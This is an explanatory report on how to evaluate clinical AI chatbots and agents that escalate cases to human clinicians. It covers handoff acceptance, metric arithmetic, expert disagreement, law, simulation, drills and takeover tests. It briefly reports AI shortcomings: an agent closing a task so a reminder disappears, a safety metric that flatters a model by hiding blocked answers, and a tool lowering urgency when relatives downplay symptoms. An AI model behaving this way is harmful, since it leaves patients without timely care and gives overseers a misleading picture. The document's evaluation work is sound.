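Liu and Liu (2026), in *Recoverability-Centered Trajectory Governance for Long-Horizon Clinical AI Agents*, give this idea a name. They write about AI agents that look after a patient for weeks and take actions of their own, such as moving appointments. Their *recovery margin* is the opportunity that remains to correct the patient's care, and it has at least three parts:

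- *Biological reserve*: whether the patient's body and the treatment window still allow an effective correction.
- *Operational reserve*: whether monitoring, human review, contact with the patient and rescue can happen within the time required.
- *Epistemic reserve*: whether there is enough reliable information to see that something needs correcting and to decide what to do.

Liu and Liu give the example of a patient on warfarin, a blood thinner that requires regular blood tests, who is travelling when a test is due. The agent reschedules the test, continues the approved dose, tells the patient that the last result was fine, and closes the task. Each step is defensible, but closing the task may remove the only reminder. As the last result ages, the epistemic reserve shrinks, and each failed attempt to contact the patient reduces the operational reserve. Nobody knows the state of the biological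 reserve, and Liu and Liu stress that a missing result is no evidence that it is intact. They also advise against combining the three reserves into one score, because a patient in good condition whom nobody can reach is still in trouble if that condition worsens.

Measuring success by finished tasks can also hide poor triage. Liu and Liu report that task completion in PatientAgentBench ranged from 93% to 100%, while triage quality ranged from 32% to 88%.

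Under their proposal, the software automatically loses some or all of its permission to act alone once the margin gets too small, and a human has to renew that permission. This has to happen early enough to leave time for detection, notification, catching up on the case, judgement and treatment.

Liu and Liu say that no prospective study has tested their framework and that nobody has validated recovery margin as a clinical measure. If the framework is right, they say, a small margin should predict missed escalations and difficult takeovers better than ordinary measures of illness severity, and using the framework should reduce such failures without too many extra alerts. They say it would need rethinking if adequately large studies found neither. They expect it to add little for short tasks that end with a clinician's review. The principle that a warning must come before it is too late is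 hardly controversial, but it is still unclear whether anyone can measure the margin well enough to trigger an alert with it.

Simple time limits are easier to check. The AI system in *From Days to Minutes* (Kim, Kung and colleagues, 2026) sorts patients' home readings of blood pressure, oxygen and weight into four levels. "Emergency" calls for contact within 60 minutes, "urgent" for contact within 24 hours, and "monitor" for a review within 14 days. The lowest level needs no action. A service with limits like these can count late escalations as well as missed ones. Poursoltan and colleagues list both among the things to measure when staff review an AI's conversations.

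### Someone who can act, with enough to go on

Being competent to act on an alert should mean being able to take the next step safely and to recognise who has to take the one after. The nurse in the running example met this standard because she could assess the man and knew which doctor to phone, even though she couldn't change his dose. If she had needed to be able to finish the case, every alert about medication would have to go to a prescriber. A coach who answers the same alert with advice about drinking more water doesn't meet the standard. Calling a clinician at once would help, but the alert would still have gone to the wrong person first, and the delay counts against the service.

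A nurse who received only the alert "user reports dizziness" would have to start from nothing. Liu and Liu draw on I-PASS, a scheme for handing over patients between hospital staff, to decide what a handoff should contain. Its letters stand for illness severity, patient summary, action list, situation awareness and contingency planning, and synthesis by the receiver. When the sender is an AI agent, they want the handoff to cover what the agent has already done, how uncertain the situation is, what still has to happen and by when, and why the agent is handing over the case. In the Tuesday case, the nurse needs to know about Saturday's dose and what the app has already told the man. If it advised him to skip tomorrow's tablet, she has to deal with that too.

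### Accepting the case

Liu and Liu consider a transfer complete only when the receiving clinician has pieced together what has happened and accepted responsibility for what is still outstanding. Many alert systems treat a case as passed on once somebody clicks "seen", but Liu and Liu write that "acknowledgment of an alert alone is insufficient". Until the transfer is complete, responsibility stays with the clinical service that already had it. If nobody accepts within a set time, the alert goes to a backup, and the software's permissions stay restricted in the meantime. A patient who is getting critically worse goes straight to urgent care without waiting for this process.

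A proposed ledger would record each required action, its deadline and the person responsible for it. An entry stays open until someone verifies that the action has happened or cancels it with a clinical reason. Transferring an entry to a colleague doesn't close it, and the colleague has to accept the transfer. A separate supervisory service does the checking, because an agent is poor at detecting problems it has already overlooked.

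Busy staff may click "accept" as automatically as they click "seen", so a click doesn't prove that the nurse has understood the case. This is why Liu and Liu also want to test takeovers directly by interrupting the AI. The rule also works only if there is someone to accept, and the user of a cheap coaching app may have no clinician. Even so, requiring acceptance prevents one foreseeable failure, in which two nurses both open an alert and each assumes that the other is dealing with it.

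### Hard cases

Suppose the nurse accepts the man's case and phones him four times, but he never answers. The decision to escalate was right, and the handoff is complete because she has taken responsibility, but he still hasn't had any help. The service should count a valid escalation and, separately, a failure to reach the patient, which lowers the reach rate. Separate counts avoid treating a justified alert as a mistake or an unanswered call as a success. The service still has to reach him, so somebody must try another route, such as contacting a relative or visiting him.

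It seems best to treat a patient's request for a human as sufficient grounds for an escalation, and to count such cases separately. The patient may have a worry that they don't want to type, even if the transcript is only about bananas and an expert reading it would probably say that no professional was needed. Liu and Liu argue that patients should be able to request human review by a route that does not depend entirely on the AI whose authority they are challenging. Counting these requests with other escalations would lower the positive predictive value, and a developer could improve the figure by making the app discourage them. Some requests, such as moving an appointment, can go to reception instead of a clinician.

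An escalation is harder to judge when the clinician reviews the case and agrees with the AI. *Why Specialist Models Still Matter* (2026) describes a system that escalates a case when its uncertainty score is above a threshold, then adjusts the threshold based on the clinician's review. It raises the threshold by 0.001 if the clinician left the system's decision unchanged, and lowers it by 0.001 if the clinician modified it. If clinicians modify the decision in a share q of escalated cases, the threshold changes by an average of 0.001 × (1 − 2q) per case, so it tends to rise as long as q is below one half.

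In effect, the rule treats a review as wasted unless the clinician changes something, and its threshold settles only when half of all reviews lead to a change. That may be appropriate for trivial questions. But if an error is 20 times as bad as a review, the appropriate threshold is 5%, and 19 out of 20 borderline reviews would not change the decision. The rule doesn't account for how bad an error would be. It would also raise the threshold if tired clinicians approved everything without reading it.

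A system that escalates everything would have perfect sensitivity, and each escalation of a patient who needed help could meet the need condition. But the other alerts would soon break the timing condition, because urgent alerts would wait in a long queue. Kim and colleagues tested a conventional set of fixed cut-offs for home readings, which came close to this. Measured against the majority judgement of clinicians, the cut-offs caught 98% of the readings that needed action within a day, but they flagged 56% of all readings as urgent. Validity therefore has to be judged for the whole stream of alerts as well as case by case.

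### Why most alerts can be unneeded even when the system is good

Take 10,000 chats, of which 1% need escalation, and a system with a sensitivity and a specificity of 95%.

| | Escalated | Not escalated | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needed a professional | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Did not need one | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 590 | 9,410 | 10,000 |

The positive predictive value is 95 ÷ 590, or 16%. About five in six alerts are unneeded, even though the system classifies 95% of the chats in each group correctly. The 9,900 ordinary chats so outnumber the serious ones that a 5% error rate among them produces most of the alerts.

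Even with perfect sensitivity, catching all 100 cases, the system would raise the value only to 17%. To reach 50%, it would have to send no more than about 95 unneeded alerts, which takes a specificity of 99%. The share of cases that need escalation matters just as much. If it were 10% instead of 1%, the original system would send 950 needed alerts and 450 unneeded ones, for a value of 68%.

For this reason, a figure from one service is a poor guide to the figure for another. The AI system that Kim and colleagues tested had a positive predictive value of 64% in an analysis where 22% of the readings needed action. If only 1% had needed action, the same sensitivity and specificity would have given a value of about 6%.

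A low value doesn't make the escalations invalid. At 16%, a service carries out about six reviews for each case that needed one. That is worthwhile if missing such a case is 20 times as bad as doing a review and there are enough staff. Many of the 495 may also have been reasonable given the information the app had, and whether they count as errors depends on how strictly the experts apply the need condition.

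### One safety filter with two very different scores

Changing what is counted can reverse an evaluation's conclusion about a system. In *Deployment protocol and base model jointly determine residual risk*, an August preprint, Wu, Nagori and Kamaleswaran (2026) tested a filter that checks a language model's answers against 15 fixed rules. The filter then lets the answer through, asks the model to repair it, blocks it, or escalates the case. Under these rules, for example, an answer must be in the right format, must not give a patient a diagnosis, and must not use another patient's records. One rule requires escalation when the model marks its own confidence as low and the answer is clinically specific enough.

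Wu and colleagues report two violation rates. The *deploy* rate counts violations in what the user would actually see, after the filter has replaced every blocked or escalated answer with a standard message. The *strict* rate also counts the blocked and escalated cases as violations. These are the results on 200 synthetic scenarios per model, with up to two attempts at repair:

| Model | Deploy rate | Strict rate | Answers blocked or escalated |
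|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 3.0% | 79.5% | 78.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.0% | 34.5% | 34.5% |
| Meditron 7B | 3.0% | 13.0% | 11.5% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 1.0% | 2.0% | 1.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 0.5% | 0.5% |

Qwen, a small open model, is almost as safe as Claude Sonnet 4.5 by the deploy rate, since a violation reached the user in only 6 of its 200 scenarios. But the filter kept that number low by blocking 60 answers and escalating 97. The strict rate counts those as failures too, so by that measure Qwen fails four times out of five. (The 157 withheld answers and the 6 violations apparently overlap, since the strict rate comes to 159 failures.) The deploy rate is more useful to a patient who wants to avoid bad advice, and the strict rate to a clinic that has to deal with the withheld cases.

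Neither rate measures valid escalations, though. The "handoff" in this study is a fixed sentence, such as "Please consult your healthcare provider". No clinician receives anything, so nobody can accept the case. It is also doubtful that these handoffs meet the need condition. Without the filter, Qwen's most common failure on these scenarios was a badly formatted answer, and it rarely managed to repair its mistakes. A formatting fault may be a good reason to withhold an answer, but it doesn't show whether the patient needs a doctor.

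In a small check that supports this, one emergency physician read 50 outputs from a larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, with the same filter applied. None of the 20 replacement messages seemed harmful, but all lacked critical information. Of the 30 answers the filter let through, 5 were potentially harmful, 2 of them at the most serious level, with errors such as a misread laboratory result. This model's deploy rate was 0.0%. With one reviewer and 30 answers, the check can't give a precise rate, but it shows that an answer can pass every rule and still need a clinician.

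### Who decides which cases needed a professional

These percentages use expert judgment as the reference standard, and experts often disagree. Kim and colleagues had six clinicians grade 500 home readings from 340 patients, with three clinicians grading each reading. All three chose the same level for only 43% of readings. When clinicians graded the same reading again, they matched their earlier grade 76% of the time on average, and one did so only 55% of the time.

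The results for the AI, which ran on Claude Opus 4.6, depend on how these grades are combined. Against the majority vote, its sensitivity for readings that needed action within a day was 88.5% and its specificity was 85.7%. With the most urgent of the three clinicians' grades as the standard, sensitivity fell to 80.0%, specificity rose to 92.0%, and positive predictive value rose from 64% to about 84%, although the AI's alerts were the same. The majority vote also left out 33 readings that all three clinicians graded differently, which are probably some of the hardest cases.

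Two physicians then re-graded the 17 readings that the AI had placed at least two levels above the majority. After discussion, they called 11 of these escalations justified and 6 debatable, meaning that the majority had been too relaxed but the AI may have gone too far. They found no clear overreactions. The "debatable" category is useful for escalations that were unneeded but reasonable.

But this exercise is weak evidence that the AI was right. The physicians could read its full reasoning before they decided, and nobody re-graded the 38 readings the AI had placed too low, so the second look could only improve its record. The company that built the system also ran the study, using past data.

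Agreement is even harder to reach in mental health. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 AI replies to invented messages from people in distress, after a 90-minute session to align their standards. Their overall agreement was 0.15 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Replies about suicide and self-harm were among the most disputed.

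The psychiatrists disagreed because they applied different standards. One gave high marks for respecting the limits of AI only when a reply reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. Another was satisfied if the reply suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. When the second psychiatrist gave a reply 4 out of 5 on this point, the first gave it a 2 in 96% of cases. Averaging those two scores gives a 3, which reflects neither psychiatrist's judgment.

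*AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) reported much better agreement between raters, with an alpha of 0.77. Six clinicians at the company Spring Health rated 90 simulated conversations, with three clinicians rating each one. They used a form with 30 items on specific behaviour, such as whether the chatbot had named a 24-hour crisis service, and received training and feedback along the way. Even so, 34% of the ratings conflicted on whether the chatbot had properly guided the user to human care. Across the whole form, the most common disagreement between two clinicians was between "best practice" and "high potential for harm".

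The difference between the two studies is probably due mostly to the questions. Clinicians can agree more easily on whether a chatbot gave a phone number than on whether its reply was good enough. But a precise form produces agreement partly by settling disputed questions in advance, so whoever writes the form decides what counts as a valid escalation. If the form requires escalation to a human for every mention of hopelessness, clinicians will apply that rule consistently whether or not it is wise.

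When few cases need escalation, even a small error rate in the experts' labels can make an accurate system look poor. Suppose 100 of 10,000 chats are serious, and the experts correctly identify all 100 but also mark 1% of the other 9,900 as serious. Their list then has 199 cases, and a system that escalated only the 100 serious chats would appear to miss about half of them.

There is no settled answer on who should write the rules. *The Clinician's Veto* (2026), which includes a survey on AI prescribing, asks who should set the confidence threshold for escalation. The options include the AI company, a regulator, the hospital, an independent clinical board, the clinician who will review the cases, and a body that includes patients. Liu and Liu would have developers supply the evidence on their model and the health system set the conditions, since only the health system knows how many staff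 it has and how fast they can respond. That division seems sensible, but it would help to involve patients or an outside board as well, because developers benefit from a standard their product meets and overworked clinics benefit from one that produces few alerts. Whoever sets the standard should set it before the test, keep the experts from seeing the AI's decision, and report how often the experts disagreed.

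### What the law asks for

California's Senate Bill 243, in effect since January 2026, requires much less than the five conditions. It covers companion chatbots, meaning systems that can meet a user's social needs and keep up a relationship over many conversations. As enacted, it requires operators to have a protocol for users who express thoughts of suicide or self-harm, including referral to a crisis service such as a hotline. Operators must publish the protocol and, from July 2027, report each year how many referrals they have made. Showing a hotline number can satisfy the referral duty, because the law doesn't require a professional to receive or accept the case, or anyone to check whether the user made contact.

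Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems, which include emergency triage software and many medical devices, so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, avoid trusting them too readily, override them and stop them. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. This comes close to the competence condition, but neither article sets a response time or defines when a case has been handed over. These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law had postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. A coaching app that is neither a medical device nor a triage tool would probably fall outside Article 14.

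## How a live handoff is tested

A service has to test its staff and message channels as well as its software to check all five conditions of a valid escalation. *Patient-Facing AI System for Symptom Guidance Using Simulated Encounters and Physician Review* cites an argument by Fraser and colleagues that such tools should go through laboratory tests first, then observational studies, then randomised ones. The usual stages, in more detail, are replaying past cases, testing with simulated patients, testing on dialogues labelled by experts, running the system silently alongside usual care, using it live under supervision, and comparing it in a randomised study. Nurses don't have to answer alerts until live use begins, so a service also needs drills and takeover tests.

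### Replay of past cases

In a replay, the evaluator runs the AI system on old cases and compares its decisions with what experts think it should have done. The records may contain facts that nobody knew at the time, which would make the system look better than it is. Kim and colleagues, whose system sorts patients' home readings by urgency, prevented this by attaching the reading's original timestamp to every database query, so the system could retrieve only data that existed at that moment. It correctly classified 23 (96%) of the 24 readings that most of the clinicians had called emergencies, but with so few emergencies the 95% confidence interval runs from about 79% to nearly 100%.

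Replaying ordinary messages can also show how many alerts a system would send at a given sensitivity. *AI safety evaluation in an underrepresented population* covers messages from patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people with low incomes. About 8% of the messages contained a hazard. The best-balanced single model sent 217 alerts per 1,000 messages and caught only 42% of the hazards. A simpler classifier, with its threshold set to catch at least 85%, sent 729 alerts per 1,000. At that setting, clinicians would read almost three quarters of the inbox, and the classifier would still miss 12 hazards per 1,000 messages.

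Old records are also finished records, whereas a patient in a chat reveals information gradually. *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (2026) tested models on triage conversations one turn at a time. On 50 simulated conversations, three expert clinicians waited for later turns and scored between 0.887 and 0.929 on weighted kappa, a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. The best model scored 0.295. A model that does well on a nurse's completed notes may therefore judge badly halfway through a conversation.

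Replay can't show what the person receiving the alert would do. *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries* (2026) tests a scheme that routes uncertain messages to human reviewers, and describes the results as "workflow simulation rather than deployment evidence". Real reviewers may be less consistent than assumed, because the messages that reach them are unusually ambiguous.

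### Simulated patients

Unlike an old record, a simulated patient can answer the AI's questions. Actors can play the part, but a language model is far cheaper. In *Multi-agent self-triage system with medical flowcharts*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) used four language models as patients to test a chatbot from the University of California San Diego. The chatbot picks one of 100 American Medical Association flowcharts and asks the patient the flowchart's yes-or-no questions until it reaches a recommendation, such as seeing a doctor.

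The four models each wrote 2,000 opening complaints, 20 for every flowchart, and the chatbot chose the right flowchart 84.66% of the time on average. The models also wrote 37,200 replies to individual flowchart questions, and the chatbot handled 99.10% of these acceptably. For most kinds of reply, this meant that it didn't confidently misread the answer and move on. Asking the patient to confirm an answer also counted as acceptable.

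The 37,200 items are single replies, not whole conversations, though Becker's Hospital Review described this as testing across more than 30,000 simulated patient interactions. If a conversation needs six replies and errors are independent, the chatbot would handle all six acceptably about 95% of the time. It would also have started on the right flowchart in only about 80% of conversations.

The results also depended on which model played the patient. The chatbot found the right flowchart for 90.6% of the complaints written by GPT-4o, but only 79.6% of those written by Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, whose complaints tended to be more generic. Real patients may be even vaguer. The test included no real patients and no handoff, and Liu and colleagues say the system can't yet detect or recover from its own errors.

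Simulation is useful because a tester can change one detail and keep everything else the same. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* tested OpenAI's consumer health tool on 60 clinician-written cases under 16 conditions each, for a total of 960 responses. The tool rated 52% of the emergencies as less urgent than they were. In borderline cases, the odds that its recommendation changed were about 12 times as high when friends or family played the symptoms down (95% interval 3.7 to 36.6), and most changes were towards less urgent care. A replay would need many pairs of nearly identical patients to detect this effect.

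Repeated simulation can also expose ordinary software faults. *SIM-UT* (2026) describes a framework for testing triage chatbots with simulated users. During the tests, one chatbot addressed a farmer as a new mother because it still had the previous scenario in memory. The developers fixed this before the next version by limiting its memory to a single session. In a live service, the same fault could put the wrong patient's history into an alert.

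Simulated conversations may be too orderly, though. *Right Destination, Wrong Journey* (2026) argues that synthetic counselling dialogues miss the dynamics of human interaction. One of its prompts for generating a crisis-line chat reserves messages 7 to 60 for exploration and 61 to 76 for a gradual close. People in distress don't follow such a schedule, and some stop replying.

The test format can also make a sensible answer look like a failure. *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (2026) examines how far apparent triage failures come from making models pick from a list instead of answering freely. In one of its cases, a clinician chose to defer because it was too early to know whether the symptoms would develop or subside. A test that listed urgency levels but gave no option to defer would have marked that answer wrong.

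### Dialogues labelled by experts

Experts have to read a conversation turn by turn to identify the message at which the AI should have raised the alarm, because neither a simulated patient nor an old record provides that information. Byun, Lott and colleagues (2026) did this for a benchmark called CRADLE-Dialogue in *Expert-Level Crisis Detection in Mental Health Conversations*.

The test dialogues are based on Reddit posts that clinicians had labelled for an earlier benchmark, *CRADLE Bench* (Byun, Lipschutz and colleagues, 2025). GPT-5 turned each post into a dialogue of about 15 turns between the poster and a listener, in one of seven settings such as a therapy session, a doctor's appointment or an online forum. The prompt also specified whether the crisis should become explicit in turns 1 to 3, in turns 4 to 6, or later. This produced 600 dialogues with 8,975 turns in total.

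Two psychologists, a postdoctoral clinical resident and a clinical social worker then labelled every turn, working in two separate teams. Each crisis in a dialogue could receive two labels:

- *Alert* marks the earliest ambiguous sign that something may be wrong.
- *Confirm* marks the turn at which the type of crisis becomes explicit, for example self-harm or domestic violence, along with whether it is past or ongoing.

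When the two annotators of a dialogue disagreed, an expert from the other team labelled the disputed turns without seeing their answers, and the majority label was used. If all three differed, the most senior psychologist's label was used. Agreement before the expert's review was moderate to good, with a kappa of 0.51 to 0.75 on turns with a crisis label. In the final labels, 226 dialogues had an Alert, 417 had a Confirm, and 160 had neither.

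Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best at finding the exact turn, with an F1 score (the harmonic mean of sensitivity and positive predictive value) of 56.85 out of 100. Its sensitivity was 63%, and together the two figures imply that about half the labels it assigned were right. Its F1 rose to 70.11 when it only had to say which labels applied somewhere in the dialogue. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash also scored higher on this second task. All of these models now have successors, so the gap between the two tasks is probably more informative than the scores.

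In one published example, a user announces being "100 days clean". The experts marked this as an Alert for a past crisis, but all six models missed it. Another user describes an abusive relationship in the past tense although the danger continues, and all six models labelled it as past. A service that ranked alerts by those labels would put this person too far down the queue.

The turn-level score is stricter than a handoff needs. If the experts place an Alert at turn 5 and the model places it at turn 6, the model gets one miss and one false alarm, even though a one-turn delay would hardly matter when a nurse needs ten minutes to respond. A model that never raised the alert would get only the miss. The labels also don't record severity, and Byun and colleagues acknowledge that the dialogues may lack features of real crisis conversations.

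Clinicians can also write the dialogues. In *Automated Safety Testing and Reporting Application for Conversational Safety Monitoring*, Szoke, Hutzler and colleagues (2026) had three clinicians write 100 transcripts to test ASTRA, a safety monitor that runs on GPT-5, with instructions to make half the risks subtle, such as a user calling life pointless. Two raters judged whether each of eight kinds of risk was present, and a third settled the 6% of ratings on which they disagreed. The raters used the same written definitions as the software, so the study couldn't test whether those definitions were right.

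### Silent running beside usual care

In *silent running*, the AI system processes new cases as they arrive, but nobody sees its output. This is the first test on the service's current patients, with its real data feeds and delays. Poursoltan and colleagues say it can show how well a model performs locally, whether it does worse for some groups, and how many alerts to expect. Because nobody acts on the alerts, it can't test whether they would help anyone.

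A chatbot can't run fully silently, because it has to talk to patients, and their answers depend on its questions. But a service can run the escalation rule silently over patients' conversations with nurses or their messages to the clinic. The service also needs a plan for when to act on a flag during the test. For example, if the system flags a message about a planned overdose that no human has read yet, someone should read it even if that compromises the test.

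Published silent runs that report numbers for a conversational system's escalations are hard to find. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a scoping review, cites Tikhomirov and colleagues, who found that researchers use the terms for silent trials inconsistently and that no formal guidance exists. The nearest example is the Dutch comparison of the automated caller Dora with clinicians' calls, although its patients did speak to the software. Dora flagged 51 of 87 patients. At that rate, a clinic with 1,000 patients would get almost 590 alerts. A silent run lets a clinic estimate this number before staff have to answer the alerts.

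### Live use under supervision, and randomised comparison

Once a clinician watches or checks real conversations, the service can count how often clinicians step in and record why. In the AMIE clinic study, the supervising physicians stopped none of the 100 chats. But a low count is hard to interpret. Poursoltan and colleagues point out that when clinicians rarely edit an AI's drafts, the drafts may be good or the clinicians may not be reading them closely. When a clinician steps in, the service also can't see what the AI would have done next. To partly get around this, supervisors can privately mark where they would have escalated and interrupt only if waiting would be unsafe.

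Supervised use still can't show that patients do better, because there is no comparison with what would have happened otherwise. The usual accuracy figures can get worse when a service works well. Suppose an app flags 100 people who each have a 30% risk of a fall, and nurses call them and halve the risk. About 15 people fall instead of 30, so the app's estimates look twice as high as they should have been.

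A randomised trial avoids this by assigning some patients or clinics to the new arrangement at random. Randomising whole clinics is often better for handoffs, because if patients in both groups share a nurse, alerts from one group lengthen the wait for the other. Where a trial isn't feasible, Poursoltan and colleagues suggest designs such as regression discontinuity, which compares patients just above a threshold with those just below it. A service could use the score that triggers a call as the threshold.

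Trials are poor at detecting rare harms. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in serious harm from 1% to 0.5%, a trial needs nearly 4,700 patients in each group, and more if it randomises clinics instead of individual patients. Most trials therefore measure something more common, such as time to contact or hospital visits. Faster calls are useful, but showing that calls were faster doesn't prove that they prevented harm.

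### A full drill

None of these stages reliably tests what happens when something goes wrong with the people or the equipment, because such problems may not occur during the study. A drill causes them deliberately. The organisers create test accounts, which actors use to send messages that look real to the staff. The staff know that the service runs drills but not when.

| Planted condition | What should happen | What the organisers record |
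|---|---|---|
| A serious message on a normal shift | The nurse opens the alert, accepts the case and calls | The time of every step |
| A harmless message | The app answers it without an alert | Any unnecessary escalation |
| The first responder is absent | The alert moves to a backup after a set time | Whether it moved, and the delay |
| The message channel fails | The system notices that delivery has not been confirmed and uses another route | How long nobody knew about the fault |
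| The patient does not answer | The nurse tries again, then uses an agreed alternative such as a relative | Attempts, reach rate and time to contact |

It makes sense to plant each fault separately at first, to see which delay each one causes, and then combine them. Suppose that in a combined test, an actor playing the dizzy man from the opening example writes at 22:00 on a Saturday that he has just fainted. The app tells him to call the emergency number and alerts the duty nurse at 22:01, but she has switched her phone off, as arranged. Ten minutes later the system sends the alert to a backup nurse, but it doesn't arrive because the organisers have blocked the app's notifications. At 22:13, having received no delivery receipt, the system makes an automated call to the backup nurse.

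The backup nurse accepts the case at 22:16 and calls the man at 22:19. He doesn't answer that call or a second one at 22:29. At 22:40 she reaches his daughter, played by a second actor, who hands him the phone. The response time is 18 minutes and the time to contact is 39 minutes. If the service has promised contact within 30 minutes, it has failed, although both nurses did what they should. The service could alert both nurses at once, which would save about ten minutes but interrupt two people every time.

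A backup channel is little use if it depends on the same server as the main one. Liu and Liu recommend testing failures of the AI agent, the separate software that supervises it, the communication route and any infrastructure they share. They also want testers to check separately that the system detected the danger, that it restricted what the agent could do, and that the alert reached someone accountable, which a log showing only "alert sent" would not confirm.

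Drills should also take place at night and at weekends. *Implementing UK Oncology Nursing Society–Informed Digital Symptom Triage With Episode-Based Review* describes a ten-week service in which 32 people with cancer reported symptoms through an app. Of the 134 red alerts, the most serious kind, 65 came outside staffed hours and went through the usual helpline and emergency routes instead of the staff dashboard. A drill during staffed hours would not have tested those routes.

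During a drill, a real alert must always take priority over a planted one, the organisers need a way to stop the exercise, and no actor should cause an ambulance to set out or a prescription to go to a pharmacy. Staff who expect a drill may be more attentive than usual, and a service can't run enough drills to measure rare failures. But drills are probably the cheapest way to find basic faults, such as a wrong phone number for the backup nurse.

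### Interrupting the AI and handing over the case

In a drill, someone can accept a case in time without understanding it. Taking over is especially hard when an AI agent has managed a patient for weeks, rescheduling tests and sending messages, because the clinician has to work out what it did. Liu and Liu propose testing takeover by stopping the agent partway through a case and having a clinician continue. They borrow from research on automated driving, which measures how quickly and how well drivers take back control.

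They would use two kinds of interruption. *Random interruptions* come at arbitrary moments and test how well an ordinary handoff works. *Risk-targeted interruptions* come when there is little opportunity left to correct the patient's care, or near the point where the agent would have to stop and get renewed permission. An evaluator should report the two separately. Most moments in a long case are uneventful, so random interruptions alone could produce a good average that is weak evidence of how well the most important handoffs work.

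The clinician's previous involvement also matters. In a *cold takeover*, she has had nothing to do with the case, while in a *warm takeover* she has taken part from time to time. A service that tests only with the patient's regular nurse will learn little about how well a night-shift clinician who doesn't know the patient can take over.

Liu and Liu would also compare four sets of information:

1. the electronic health record alone
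2. the record and the agent's raw history
3. the record and a structured handoff from the AI to the clinician
4. the record, the structured handoff and extra support for following the state of the case

Comparing the raw history with the structured handoff would show whether a summary helps or leaves out something the clinician could have found in the full history. The last comparison would show whether a more elaborate display is worth building.

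In Liu and Liu's warfarin example, an evaluator could stop the agent the day before the postponed blood test is due and ask a nurse to take over with only the health record. She might see that the last result was normal and conclude that no action is needed. With a structured handoff, she should see that the test is still outstanding and when it is due.

They propose measuring whether the takeover was completed, how long after the interruption the clinician accepted responsibility, how accurately she reconstructed the case, whether she recognised the unfinished tasks and ordered them correctly, her workload, and the quality of her later decisions. Speed alone would be a bad measure because the nurse who sees a normal result and moves on would be the fastest.

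So far this is a proposal with no results. It would also be expensive to run. Two kinds of interruption, two levels of involvement and four sets of information make 16 combinations, and because a clinician can take over a given case cold only once, ten takeovers per combination would need 160 separate sessions. A small service could start with the most worrying combination, a cold takeover at a risky moment with the information its nurses actually get. Liu and Liu argue that until a developer has shown that interruption and handoff are safe, the case for letting the agent carry on alone is incomplete.

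### What zero failures can rule out

Suppose a service observes 100 conversations and finds no dangerous failure. If the true failure rate is p and conversations are independent, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)^100. The upper end of the exact 95% interval is the rate at which this chance falls to 2.5%:

(1 − p)^100 = 0.025, so p = 1 − 0.025^(1/100) ≈ 0.036.

The true failure rate could therefore be as high as 3.6%, or one conversation in 28. The common "rule of three", which divides 3 by the number of conversations, gives 3% because it uses a one-sided 95% limit. Neither figure is reassuring for a service with 10,000 conversations a month, since a 3.6% rate would mean 360 failures. To lower the upper limit to 1 in 1,000, the service would need almost 3,700 conversations in a row without a failure.

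Only the cases that needed escalation count toward sensitivity. *The Potential of Large Language Models in Gynecologic Oncology Telephone Triage* reports that three models all classified the 12 most urgent test cases correctly. With only 12 cases, a perfect score is consistent with a true sensitivity as low as 74%. The paper warns against reading much into the result because the cases were few, fictional and fairly clear-cut. ASTRA found every transcript in which a user indicated thoughts of self-harm, but the confidence interval for its sensitivity still extends down to 84%.

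*Copewell* (2026) reports that a mental wellness system made up of several AI agents flagged all 30 crisis scenarios in a test. The lower end of the 95% confidence interval for that detection rate is 88%. In the same test, the system also tended to flag harmless exaggeration as a crisis, which makes misses less likely.

The confidence interval accounts only for chance, not for a poor choice of test cases. If the testers wrote 1,000 variations on the same obvious chest pain, a perfect score would give a very narrow interval, but the result would apply only to cases like that one.

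### The misses that nobody reviews

Another problem in live services is that staff tend to review only the cases the AI escalated. Suppose the AI handles 10,000 chats and escalates 400, and reviewers judge 300 of those escalations valid. The positive predictive value is 75%, but sensitivity could be almost anything because nobody has reviewed the other 9,600 chats.

To estimate it, the service has to read a random sample of those chats. If it reads 480 and finds 3 that needed a professional, the calculation is:

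- Share missed in the sample: 3 ÷ 480 = 0.625%
- Estimated misses among all 9,600: 0.00625 × 9,600 = 60
- Estimated sensitivity: 300 ÷ (300 + 60) = 83%

This estimate is rough because it depends on three chats. The 95% exact interval for the share missed runs from about 0.13% to 1.8%, or roughly 12 to 174 misses, so sensitivity could be anywhere from about 63% to 96%. If the service read four times as many chats and found 12 misses, the estimate would still be 83%, but the interval would narrow to about 74% to 91%. Even if the service had found no misses in the original 480, there could still be about 73 among the 9,600.

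Reading 480 chats takes time. A service can review a larger share of the suspicious ones, such as those that mention pain or in which the model's confidence was low, as long as it also samples the rest at random and weights the results accordingly. Reading only suspicious chats finds more misses per hour, but it leaves out the misses in chats without these signs.

*Real-world use and evaluation of a generative AI chatbot* describes a failed escalation in jAImes, a chatbot that a patient foundation runs for people who want information about Parkinson's disease. One explicitly suicidal conversation did not trigger the emergency protocol, and the evaluators found it only when they reviewed records later. They confirmed critical events through only two review pathways, so the study doesn't estimate how many others there were. The chatbot had entered public use without a formal validation study,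 and the evaluators say that later monitoring cannot undo that user's exposure.

### Testing again after a change

A test result applies only to the software version and working arrangements that were tested. The three models that Yang and Wu compared usually disagreed about what to do, so a service that changes its model may also change many of its escalation decisions.

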